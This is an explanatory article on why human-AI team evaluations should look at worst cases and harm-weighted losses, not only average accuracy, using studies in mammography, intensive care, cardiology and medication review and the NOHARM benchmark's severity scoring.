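# Measuring Human-AI Team Performance by Worst Cases Rather Than the Average

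## What does an evaluation of a human-AI team usually measure?

The simplest human-AI team is one person making a decision with an AI system's output in view. For example, a radiologist might be looking at the abdominal X-ray of a small child with stomach pain. One possible cause is intussusception, in which a stretch of bowel slides into the stretch next to it and can cut off its own blood supply. An AI model has already processed the image and displays the prompt "intussusception suspected". The radiologist weighs the prompt against what the image seems to show and decides whether to send the child for an ultrasound.

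To find out whether the prompt helps, researchers can compare decisions on the same X-rays under three conditions. In the *human alone* condition, radiologists read the X-rays without the AI. In the *AI alone* condition, the model's output is used unchecked as the decision. In the *team* condition, radiologists read the X-rays with the prompt. Each X-ray is one *case*, or decision problem.

Some mistakes on this X-ray do far more harm than others. A healthy child sent for an ultrasound loses an afternoon, but a child with intussusception who is sent home may lose part of the bowel or die. A *loss* is a number for how harmful an outcome is, with 0 for no harm and higher numbers for worse harm. The losses from all the cases, ordered from the best outcome to the worst, form the *distribution of losses*. For most assisted decisions, this distribution probably has many zeros, some small losses,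 and a few large ones at the far end, which statisticians call the *tail*. The *mean loss* is the average over all the cases. If every error counts as 1, regardless of how much harm it did, the mean loss is the error rate.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Most studies count right and wrong answers rather than score losses. *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the reader gets right. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the disease that the reader flags, so low sensitivity means many misses. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the disease that the reader clears, so low specificity means many false alarms.

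Figures for all three conditions appear in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, a multicenter study in which three radiologists read children's X-rays with and without an AI model:

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Team | 47.6% | 93.0% |

With the AI's help, the radiologists raised far fewer false alarms. Most of that gain came from one radiologist, whose specificity rose 37.6 points from 55%. As a group, they still missed about half of the children with the condition, slightly more than before, though the changes in each reader's sensitivity were small enough to be due to chance. The AI alone missed fewer than one in five.

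Accuracy combines sensitivity and specificity into one number that depends on the *case mix*, which is how often each kind of case occurs. If half the X-rays show intussusception, the figures above give an accuracy of 63% for the radiologists alone, 70% for the team and 82% for the AI alone. If only one X-ray in twenty shows it, the radiologists alone reach 76% and the team 91%, while the AI alone stays at 82%. The team moves from well behind the AI to well ahead of it, although neither has become any better at detecting the condition. The two are equally accurate when about one X-ray in four shows it. With the second case mix, a hospital could truthfully report that its team is right nine times in ten, even though the team misses more than half of the children who have the condition.

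### How researchers sum up the results

Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately avoids that problem. But both are still averages, one over the sick and one over the healthy, and the main result is usually how much they differ between two conditions. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, which pools 20 datasets, found that AI assistance raised sensitivity by 13 percentage points and specificity by 2. This is a large gain, since physicians without it had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 94%. But a missed hairline crack in a toe lowers sensitivity as much as a missed broken neck.

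Some trials do try to measure a rare and serious error. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared AI-supported screening with the standard reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers found between a clear screening and the next appointment. Some of these were missed at the screening, and some were not yet there to see. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93, in a trial of 105,934 women.

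Few experiments are anywhere near that size, and the best-known attempt to combine them uses only averages. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and includes only papers that gave results for the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, the meta-analysis converts each comparison into an effect size called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two conditions' mean scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, with a small correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that one condition's mean is half a standard deviation above the other's.

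The teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human and the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). One experiment in the collection shows how both can be true. Teams were 69% accurate at judging whether hotel reviews were fake, which was better than people alone (55%) but worse than the AI alone (73%). In the same experiment's bird-classification task, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the team 90%. Across the collection, teams generally outperformed the stronger partner when that partner was the human and did worse than the stronger partner when it was the AI.

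The same three researchers have since automated this work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers, this time for generative AI only. Their run of October 26, 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Human-AI teams again did better on average than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35). However, papers could now qualify without testing the AI alone, and only 171 of the effect sizes come with that comparison. For the rest, we can't tell whether the person added anything to the AI.

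Averages are the most common measure elsewhere as well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on when people follow AI advice and found that 16 used decision accuracy, more than used any other objective measure. Theorists use accuracy too. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) defines a successful team as one that is more accurate than its more accurate member.

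The experiments are also short. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found a median of 30 main-task trials, usually in one session and without feedback on the right answers. They were interested in learning, and they criticize most studies for reporting only average performance across trials, which hides any improvement. Short experiments can also miss rare harm. If one case in a thousand is a kind that leads to disaster, a set of 30 has about a 3% chance of including at least one, and recruiting more people to judge the same 30 cases doesn't change that chance.

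Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) noted that many of their experiments reduce performance to a single accuracy figure, although a relatively rare error in radiology or bail decisions can do enormous harm. It may then be worth keeping a human who prevents those errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. The researchers suggested a composite score that includes the expected harm from each kind of error. In medicine, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, called for a shared set of outcomes that puts safety and errors first. They found only ten eligible studies. Two allowed a pooled comparison of diagnostic accuracy, and the resulting interval ran from a twelvefold drop to a 33-fold rise, which is too wide to show whether accuracy fell or rose.

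### Why rare events barely move an average

The 2024 proposal would score errors by their severity, which replaces the error rate with the mean loss. This is an improvement, but the mean loss is still an average, so an event counts only in proportion to how often it happens. In an invented example of 10,000 X-rays, an unnecessary ultrasound has a loss of 1 and a serious miss has a loss of 100.

| | Human alone | Team |
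|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary ultrasounds | 1,000 | 500 |
| Serious misses | 5 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 89.95% | 94.90% |
| Mean loss | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average loss over the 10 worst cases | 50.5 | 100 |

The team makes about half as many errors, and its accuracy is five points higher. Its mean loss is the same, but it makes twice as many serious misses.

Five extra misses among 10,000 cases lower accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, which is far outweighed by the gain from the 500 ultrasounds saved. Chance variation alone would also hide a change that small. With about a thousand errors in 10,000 cases, repeating the study would typically give about 30 more or fewer errors, so nobody could detect a change of five from the total.

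A mean loss can reflect severe harm if the scores penalize it heavily enough. If a serious miss scores 1,000 instead of 100, the mean loss is 0.60 for the human alone and 1.05 for the team. However, enough small reductions in loss will always offset a catastrophe in the mean, and the scores determine how many it takes.

### What "worst case" can mean

People who find averages too forgiving often ask about the worst case instead, and they may have any of four things in mind.

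Taken literally, the worst case is the single worst outcome in the data, such as the child who came to the most harm. This measure is easy to understand but a poor basis for comparing conditions, because the comparison depends on only one case from each. It also can't improve as a study adds cases. Given the same quality of care, the worst outcome among 10,000 patients will usually be worse than the worst among 100.

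A steadier measure is the average loss over a worst fraction of cases, such as the 1% with the highest losses. The last row of the table above gives this average for the worst 0.1%, and it clearly shows the doubling of serious misses. The standard measure of this kind is conditional value at risk (CVaR).

The concern may instead be the worst group of cases or users. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a comparison of readers in Singapore, splits the results by experience. Senior residents had the lowest sensitivity without AI, at 55.4%, and junior residents had the lowest with it, at 61.6%. The worst group's sensitivity therefore rose by 6.2 points, but this compares two different groups. Consultants gained 2 points, which could have been due to chance. A breakdown like this helps identify who gains least from the AI, but each group's figure is still an average,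 with the same problems.

Finally, "worst case" can mean performance when the AI is wrong. Researchers call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance, and 13 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured it. This selects cases by the quality of the advice, whereas a worst fraction selects them by how much harm followed, so the two can select different cases. A radiologist who catches every false prompt performs perfectly when the AI is wrong, but may still cause serious harm by dismissing a correct prompt.

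Most of what follows concerns two measures. The average over a worst fraction of outcomes shows how bad the rare outcomes are, and performance when the AI is wrong covers the cases in which the AI can lead a person into them. Those cases may be few. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI help greatly improved readers' overall performance, but the AI missed an abnormality in about 3% of cases, and readers followed it in 70% of those misses.

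How people work with the AI seems to affect team performance a good deal. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analyzed data from 667 people who answered questions alone and then in conversation with a language model. People improved even on questions the model could not solve by itself. The paper also reanalyzed an older dataset of 1,621 people, in which the teams saw the AI's advice and explanation but could not talk to it. On average, those teams beat both the people alone and the AI alone, but they did worse than the people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

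## Can a good average hide worse outcomes on some cases?

Yes, and real experiments show this as well as invented ones. Researchers can see the worse outcomes only when they split the results, for example by how hard the case was or whether the AI was right. An early example comes from breast cancer screening, where software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms since the late 1990s. Researchers call these marks *prompts*.

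### Mammography with and without prompts

In a British trial that Paul Taylor and colleagues published in 2004, 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) examined 180 cases, 60 of which were cancers. Each reader read every case twice, once with and once without prompts from a tool called R2 ImageChecker, and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The prompts made no significant difference to average sensitivity or specificity. Taylor's team also found no evidence that the prompts affected able and less able readers differently.

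Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed the same decisions to see whether gains and losses had cancelled out. They gave each cancer a *difficulty*, d, the share of readers who missed it without prompts. If 10 of the 50 readers missed a cancer, its difficulty is 0.2. The average difficulty was 0.24, and 18 of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of 0 because every reader caught them. They also gave each reader a *discriminating ability*, s, calculated as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, again without prompts. A perfect reader scores 1, and a reader who recalls healthy women as often as women with cancer scores 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

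The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from other quantities. They fitted one model to the readings without prompts and another to the readings with prompts. Each model gives the probability p that a reader with ability s recalls a woman whose cancer has difficulty d. It does so through the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which it treats as a sum of terms in d and s, including squares, cubes and products of the two. The products let the effect of difficulty depend on who is reading. To avoid fitting noise, a stepwise procedure kept a term only if it improved the fit by more than a set penalty. The estimated effect of the prompts is the difference between the two models:

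impact(d, s) = p(d, s) with prompts − p(d, s) without prompts

On a plot of this difference, the prompts seemed to help with easier cancers and to hinder the most discriminating readers. Povyakalo and colleagues used the plot to choose cut-offs, at an ability of 0.65 and a difficulty of 0.5, and then analysed the raw decisions. For the 44 less discriminating readers, prompts raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six most discriminating readers, prompts lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 percentage points (3.4 to 25.7).

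The loss per decision was about nine times the gain, but the gain applied to far more decisions. Without prompts, the 44 readers were right in 1,776 of 1,977 decisions on the easier cancers, so a rise of 1.6 points means about 32 more correct decisions. The six readers were right in 36 of 89 decisions on the difficult ones, so a fall of 14.5 points means about 13 fewer. Their share of correct decisions on those cancers falls from 40% to about 26%, which is below the 29% that the other readers managed without prompts.

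The 14.5 points may be too high, because the researchers chose the groups after seeing the data. Searching a plot for the places where an effect looks large, and then measuring it there, tends to exaggerate it, and the confidence intervals don't allow for the search. Some of the six readers may also have been lucky in the readings that put them at the top, in which case they would have done worse on a second reading with or without prompts, an effect called regression to the mean. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because readers' ability scores had no significant correlation with their sensitivity, but the p-value of 0.08 is weak reassurance. The choice of difficult cancers would have had the opposite effect, because any cancer that readers had missed through bad luck without prompts should have looked easier the second time. It's probably safest to treat the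 result as good evidence that the effects varied, but a poor estimate of how much.

The reanalysis also doesn't show why the best readers did worse. Wrong prompts are an obvious possible cause, since the tool correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. However, when the researchers analysed correctly and incorrectly prompted cancers separately, the change for the six readers was not significant in either set.

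### What happened when the tool missed the cancer

Members of the same group had already tested wrong prompts more directly. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used 60 new cases, including 30 cancers. The tool had missed 20 of the cancers, a much higher share than in the original trial. It had marked the wrong place in 11 of them and nothing in the other nine. Twenty readers from Taylor's trial read the cases with prompts.

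They recalled 52% of the cancers. This was so low that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to look at the same films without prompts, to check whether the cancers were just very hard to see. Those readers recalled 68%.

| Cancers | Recalled without prompts | Recalled with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Marked in the wrong place (11) | 66% | 53% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 46% | 21% |

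The gap was widest for cancers with no prompts. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers had come to treat a film without prompts as probably normal. The tool placed about two prompts on an average case, so a film with none stood out, and in ordinary use it would often be sensible to assume that such a film was normal. But readers didn't necessarily notice when that assumption stopped being sensible. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire. Four of them thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than in the original trial.

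An important weakness of the comparison is that readers weren't assigned to the two groups at random, because the researchers planned the second experiment only after seeing the first. The groups had different mixes of professions, and the readers with prompts also did nine points worse on cancers that the tool had marked correctly. That difference could be due to chance, or those readers may have been somewhat weaker. Subtracting those nine points still leaves a 16-point gap on the unmarked cancers. A gap also remained after the researchers removed six cancers that were probably invisible on the films, with recall of the unmarked ones at 54% without prompts and 33% with them.

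### Good and bad predictions in intensive care

People also make mistakes by following tools newer than the mammography prompts of the early 2000s, which are crude by today's standards. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) describes a study by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, as one of the largest human experiments in this area. The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses in the study each reviewed ten past intensive-care patients and rated their concern for each one on a scale up to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

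Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. There were four display conditions:

- no AI help
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that pointed out relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

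The percentages show how far the AI moved participants' concern, relative to how well they told the two kinds of patient apart without AI. They are not percentages of errors or of patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants without AI give emergency patients an average concern of 7 and other patients an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement moves concern 1.8 points in the right direction. A 100% deterioration moves it 3 points in the wrong direction, so an emergency patient gets a 4, the same concern as a patient in no danger.

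An average over such cases could still look very good. If every prediction were either highly accurate, with a gain of 60%, or highly misleading, with a loss of 108%, the average would improve as long as fewer than about 36% of predictions were misleading. An AI that misled people about one patient in ten would produce an average gain of 43%, but people would be unable to recognize an emergency in that tenth patient, whom they might well have judged correctly without AI. In the experiment, the algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy, and its misleading predictions made the nurses perform worse on those cases.

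Explanations did little to prevent this. Annotations alone had a similar effect to predictions, though a weaker one, and adding them to predictions made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), people followed inaccurate predictions even when the accompanying data didn't support them. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and a less striking display might have had less influence. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment in radiology, found that the format of a language model's advice had a large effect. But its comparison with unaided physicians concerns overall accuracy, so it doesn't show which format best protects people from wrong advice.

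The study had enough participants that chance differences between people probably don't explain the intensive-care results. Having only ten patients is a bigger limitation, because the figures for the most misleading predictions must come from very few cases, and different patients could give quite different figures. Most participants were also students, and they rated their concern rather than deciding on treatment. Because the researchers wanted to cover strong, mediocre and poor predictions, the study shows how people respond to a bad prediction but not how often they would see one at work.

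### Dividing the results by whether the AI was right

The simplest way to split the cases is by whether the AI gave the right answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) split ten datasets this way in *Beyond AI advice*. The datasets held more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right 77% of the time.

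Berger and colleagues compared people with AI advice to people deciding alone and to a method called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method by combining judgments that people had made without help. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people deciding alone. The figures for AI advice are calculated from the differences reported in the study.

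| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI advice | +5.5 | −5.3 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | +15.9 | −17.2 |

Correct advice helped about as much as wrong advice hurt. The average gain of roughly three points came only because the AI was right more than three times as often as it was wrong. If its accuracy fell to 50%, for example on unfamiliar kinds of cases, and people kept responding to its advice in the same way, the gain would disappear.

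The confirmation tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, but it did worst when the AI was wrong. This is because people who had the right answer kept it 80% of the time after seeing wrong advice, while tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The tie-breakers probably did poorly because cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. When the AI was correct, tie-breakers sided with it in 71% of disagreements, while people given advice switched to the AI's answer in only 34%. A hospital that chose between the two methods by average accuracy would pick the tree, which could be a mistake if the cases the AI gets wrong were also the dangerous ones.

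A display that improves average accuracy can also make outcomes worse on some cases. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Some people saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw what it concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, with a short explanation of each verdict. The fuller display raised people's average accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%.

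| | Verdict only | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |

People became more accurate mostly by agreeing with the AI more often, and they got no better at telling good advice from bad. The total number of errors fell, but *joint failures*, in which the AI and the person are both wrong, rose from 14.1% to 16.1% of all decisions.

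The drop in overriding across the four versions of the display could be due to chance. The drop from showing the two conclusions separately, with or without explanations, was statistically significant, from 41.9% to 35.8%. It came entirely from cases where the conclusions agreed. In those cases, people overrode wrong advice 25% of the time when they could see the agreement and 37.5% of the time when they couldn't. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its conclusions agreed, so the agreement that reassured people was no evidence that the AI was right. Nobody in this experiment judged the cars without AI, so the researchers could compare displays but couldn't tell whether the advice helped.

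In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the physicians with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. Scores also varied more in the group given errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7, as one would expect if some answers were fine and others very poor.

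An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found even larger differences. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

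Some of that drop would probably have happened without any AI, if the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read. Without a human-alone condition, researchers can't tell whether wrong advice misled people or only failed to help them with cases they would have got wrong anyway.

### Cases where help reduced serious errors

AI help can also make bad outcomes less common. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with nine general cardiologists and the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist wrote an assessment alone and another wrote one with help from AMIE, an experimental medical AI from Google. Specialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unassisted ones and 13.1% of the assisted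 ones, or about 26 patients versus 14. Assisted cardiologists also left out important content about half as often.

This is a large reduction in errors that matter, and a study that counted every error equally might have missed it. But the cardiologists reported that in 6.5% of cases, AMIE made up something that was probably clinically significant. The trial didn't split errors by whether AMIE was right, so some of the 14 could be errors AMIE introduced.

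In a smaller experiment, pharmacists with AI help did better on the most dangerous errors but worse on one common type. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, hid 91 prescribing errors in 40 fictional patient records. An expert panel judged that 29 of these could cause serious harm. Pharmacists with AI help caught 66% of the serious errors, about 1.5 times as many as pharmacists alone, and the AI alone caught 52%. Over all the errors, pharmacists' accuracy was 61% with AI help and 46% without it. But for wrong doses and dosing schedules, accuracy was lower with AI help, at 43% compared with 52%. A report of overall accuracy alone would have left out both this decline and the result for serious errors. Only six pharmacists took part and the overall difference between conditions was not statistically significant,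 so all of these figures are uncertain.

Average harm scores can also hide worse outcomes on some cases. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records written by physicians and by two language models for patients with acute poisoning. Average potential harm was low in every group, but of the 256 records in each group, eight from one model (3.1%) and five from the other (2%) had high harm scores, compared with two from physicians (0.8%). This compares AI alone with physicians alone, so a physician who checked the models' drafts might have caught the problems or been misled by them.

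Fewer clinician errors may not mean fewer harmed patients. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes two studies of essentially the same AI tool in primary care. In the first, clinicians with the tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. In the second, a randomized trial, they wrote better treatment plans, but the tool did not significantly reduce, in the statistical sense, the share of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days.

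### Which findings recur

The best-supported finding is that people do worse with wrong advice than with none. It appears in Alberdi's mammography experiments, the intensive-care experiment, the pooled results from ten datasets, and Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis of an older dataset. These studies cover experts, students and members of the public, and AI tools two decades apart. The size of the effect varies widely. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about five points in the ten datasets, while in mammography it more than halved the detection of unmarked cancers.

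Several experiments also suggest that people struggle to tell when the AI is wrong. Follow-up analyses of the intensive-care data pointed to this difficulty. It explains why the used-car display, and AI advice in general, could raise accuracy without protecting people from errors. Training didn't prevent the problem among the physicians in Pakistan, but whether it helped is unknown because there was no comparison group of untrained physicians.

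The idea that AI help mainly harms the best readers on the hardest cases comes only from the Povyakalo reanalysis. Other evidence about skill is mixed. Experience partly protected the radiologists in the Dratsch experiment. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an AI's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists, so specialists would have less to gain from taking the risk. The loss of around 100% on the most misleading predictions also comes from one experiment, with ten patients. The evidence that AI help reduces serious errors comes from two small studies that defined "serious" differently.

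Most of these experiments count errors without scoring the resulting losses, so they show that a good average can hide more mistakes on some cases, but not how much harm those mistakes would do. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tries to measure that harm for medical advice.

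## How should the harm of a wrong decision be scored?

Any measure of the worst outcomes depends on the losses assigned to them, so it can distinguish disasters from ordinary mistakes only if disasters are assigned larger losses. Suppose that every error counts as a loss of 1 and a team gets 10% of its cases wrong. Its worst 1% of cases are all errors, so their average loss is 1. That average would still be 1 if the team halved its errors, or if each error became ten times more dangerous.

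Researchers can score a decision as right or wrong, weight misses and false alarms differently, grade errors by severity, or assign a number to each grade. Each successive method captures more of the harm but requires more judgment from the scorer.

### Unequal costs for misses and false alarms

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set the loss of a miss at 1 and the loss of a false alarm at ℓ:

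mean loss = share of misses + ℓ × share of false alarms

If ℓ is 1, this is the error rate. If ℓ is 0.1, one miss is as bad as ten false alarms.

In the intussusception study, the radiologists raised fewer false alarms with AI help but missed slightly more cases. If one X-ray in twenty shows the condition, the AI lowers their mean loss unless a miss is more than about 144 times as bad as a false alarm. If half the X-rays show it, that threshold falls to about eight. Even a ratio of 144 isn't absurd, because a child whose condition is missed can die. Both thresholds assume that the small rise in misses wasn't due to chance.

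Checking the AI's answer also has a cost, which Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, include in their model. A correct decision earns 1 point and a mistake loses β points. The person can accept the AI's recommendation at no cost, or solve the case alone at a cost of λ points. If the AI is right with probability c, accepting earns c − (1 − c)β on average. If the person is right with probability a, solving earns a − (1 − a)β − λ. Accepting is therefore at least as good when

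c ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

If the person is always right and checking loses half a point, the threshold rises from 75% when β is 1 to 95% when β is 9, so more harmful mistakes call for more checking.

In this model, the AI's accuracy doesn't matter on cases that the person solves alone. Training can therefore improve the team's results by trading accuracy on those cases for accuracy on others. Bansal's team trained a simple model this way to predict deaths in hospital. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points, while the team's expected utility, or average points, rose from 0.69 to 0.76. But that calculation used the AI's own confidence. When the researchers used the actual right and wrong answers, average points fell from 0.80 to 0.77. They also simulated the person and assumed that the person never made a mistake. The scoring model gives every mistake the same penalty, β, whether it is catastrophic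 or trivial.

Researchers can avoid deciding how much worse one kind of error is than the other by reporting the two separately. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with physicians on triage decisions, and reported a rate of harm, for care wrongly recommended or withheld, and a rate of "overburden", for unnecessary care. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, but the physicians had an advantage because a majority vote of physicians defined the right answers. Separate rates can't rank two systems if each does better on one of them. When deciding whether patients could look after themselves at home, one model caused less overburden than several others but substantially more harm when the researchers reworded the cases.

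### Severity grades and weights

Severity grades usually run from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. They rank harms but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so researchers can count how many cases reach each grade but can't average the grades directly. To average them, researchers need *weights*, which are numbers that set how many mild errors count as much as one severe error.

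Changing the weights given to errors of different severity can reverse whether the team or the human alone scores better. In the invented example below, the team makes more severe errors than the human alone but fewer moderate ones. The last two rows use the weights from the first and latest versions of NOHARM.

| Errors in 1,000 cases | Human alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 4 |
| Moderate | 10 | 3 |
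| Mild | 20 | 20 |
| Total, all errors equal | 32 | 27 |
| Total, mild 1, moderate 5, severe 25 | 120 | 135 |
| Total, mild 1, moderate 8, severe 24 | 148 | 140 |

The team scores better if all errors count equally, worse with the first version's weights, and better again with the latest weights. It makes two more severe errors and seven fewer moderate ones, so it scores worse whenever a severe error counts more than 3.5 times as much as a moderate one.

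Hospital safety scores have long had this problem. *The problem with composite indicators* warns that different weights might give a hospital almost any rank. One of its examples is PSI-90, an American score that combines the rates of several complications. The original version gave more weight to more common complications regardless of the harm they did, so pressure ulcers counted 18 times as much as hip fractures after surgery. *Measurement matters* shows that accidental punctures and cuts made up 38% of the score in the 2017 version and less than 1% in the 2018 version. The score helps determine financial penalties, and changes to the penalty calculations cost hospitals millions.

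Weighting errors by harm can reveal differences that a typical case would not. *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians* compared interpretations of acid–base disorders. The researchers set the weights in advance and penalized false reassurance about mixed disorders most heavily. ChatGPT's mean harm score was 0.184, almost three times the physicians' 0.064. Both had a median of 0, so the difference came from the half or fewer of cases with a harm score above zero.

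Weights also determine which kinds of harm count most. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had five language models rate medical answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including loss of privacy and unnecessary expense. They gave factual errors a weight of 0.25 and the promotion of pseudoscience and similar harms only 0.05, and they describe these weights as expert judgment not drawn from any single study. But they call an answer "critical" if the median rating reaches 0.4 on any of the seven, whatever its weight. This cutoff keeps low ratings for other harms from hiding a high one. An answer rated 1 for pseudoscience and 0 for everything else would be critical, even though its weighted total is only 0.05.

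### How NOHARM scores medical advice

NOHARM attaches severity to specific medical actions. Its 100 base cases come from real consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, and the latest version has 1,100 tasks. The researchers used eight language models to generate good and bad options for each case, then reduced them to 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or prescribing a drug. Three physicians, most of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9:

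| Rating | The action is | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | inappropriate | severe, moderate or mild if someone carries it out |
| 4, 5 or 6 | uncertain | not graded |
| 7, 8 or 9 | appropriate | mild, moderate or severe if someone leaves it out |

Recommending an inappropriate action, such as opioids for a simple urinary infection, is an error of *commission*. Leaving out an appropriate one, such as antibiotics for the same infection, is an error of *omission*.

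An error counts as severe only if all three physicians graded it severe. If one of them chose moderate, the error counts as moderate. This rule can miss many severe harms, but it very rarely counts a lesser harm as severe. If each physician independently recognizes a severe harm 80% of the time, all three do so only 51% of the time. If each independently mistakes a lesser harm for a severe one 10% of the time, all three do so once in 1,000 cases.

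*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses the opposite rule, keeping the more severe grade where two clinicians disagreed about a harm. With equally reliable raters, this rule would catch 96% of severe harms but also wrongly upgrade 19% of lesser ones. Two studies could therefore report very different rates of severe harm from the same advice. NOHARM's rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

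The latest version's main score is a severity-weighted F1. *Precision* is the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, and *recall* is the share of appropriate actions that the answer recommends. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The combined score is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so an answer can't score well by listing everything or by recommending almost nothing. Severity weighting counts each action in proportion to the harm at stake: 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. If a case has one appropriate action of each grade, an answer that leaves out one of them has an ordinary recall of 67%. Its weighted recall is 97% if the missing action is the mild one, but 27% if it is the severe one.

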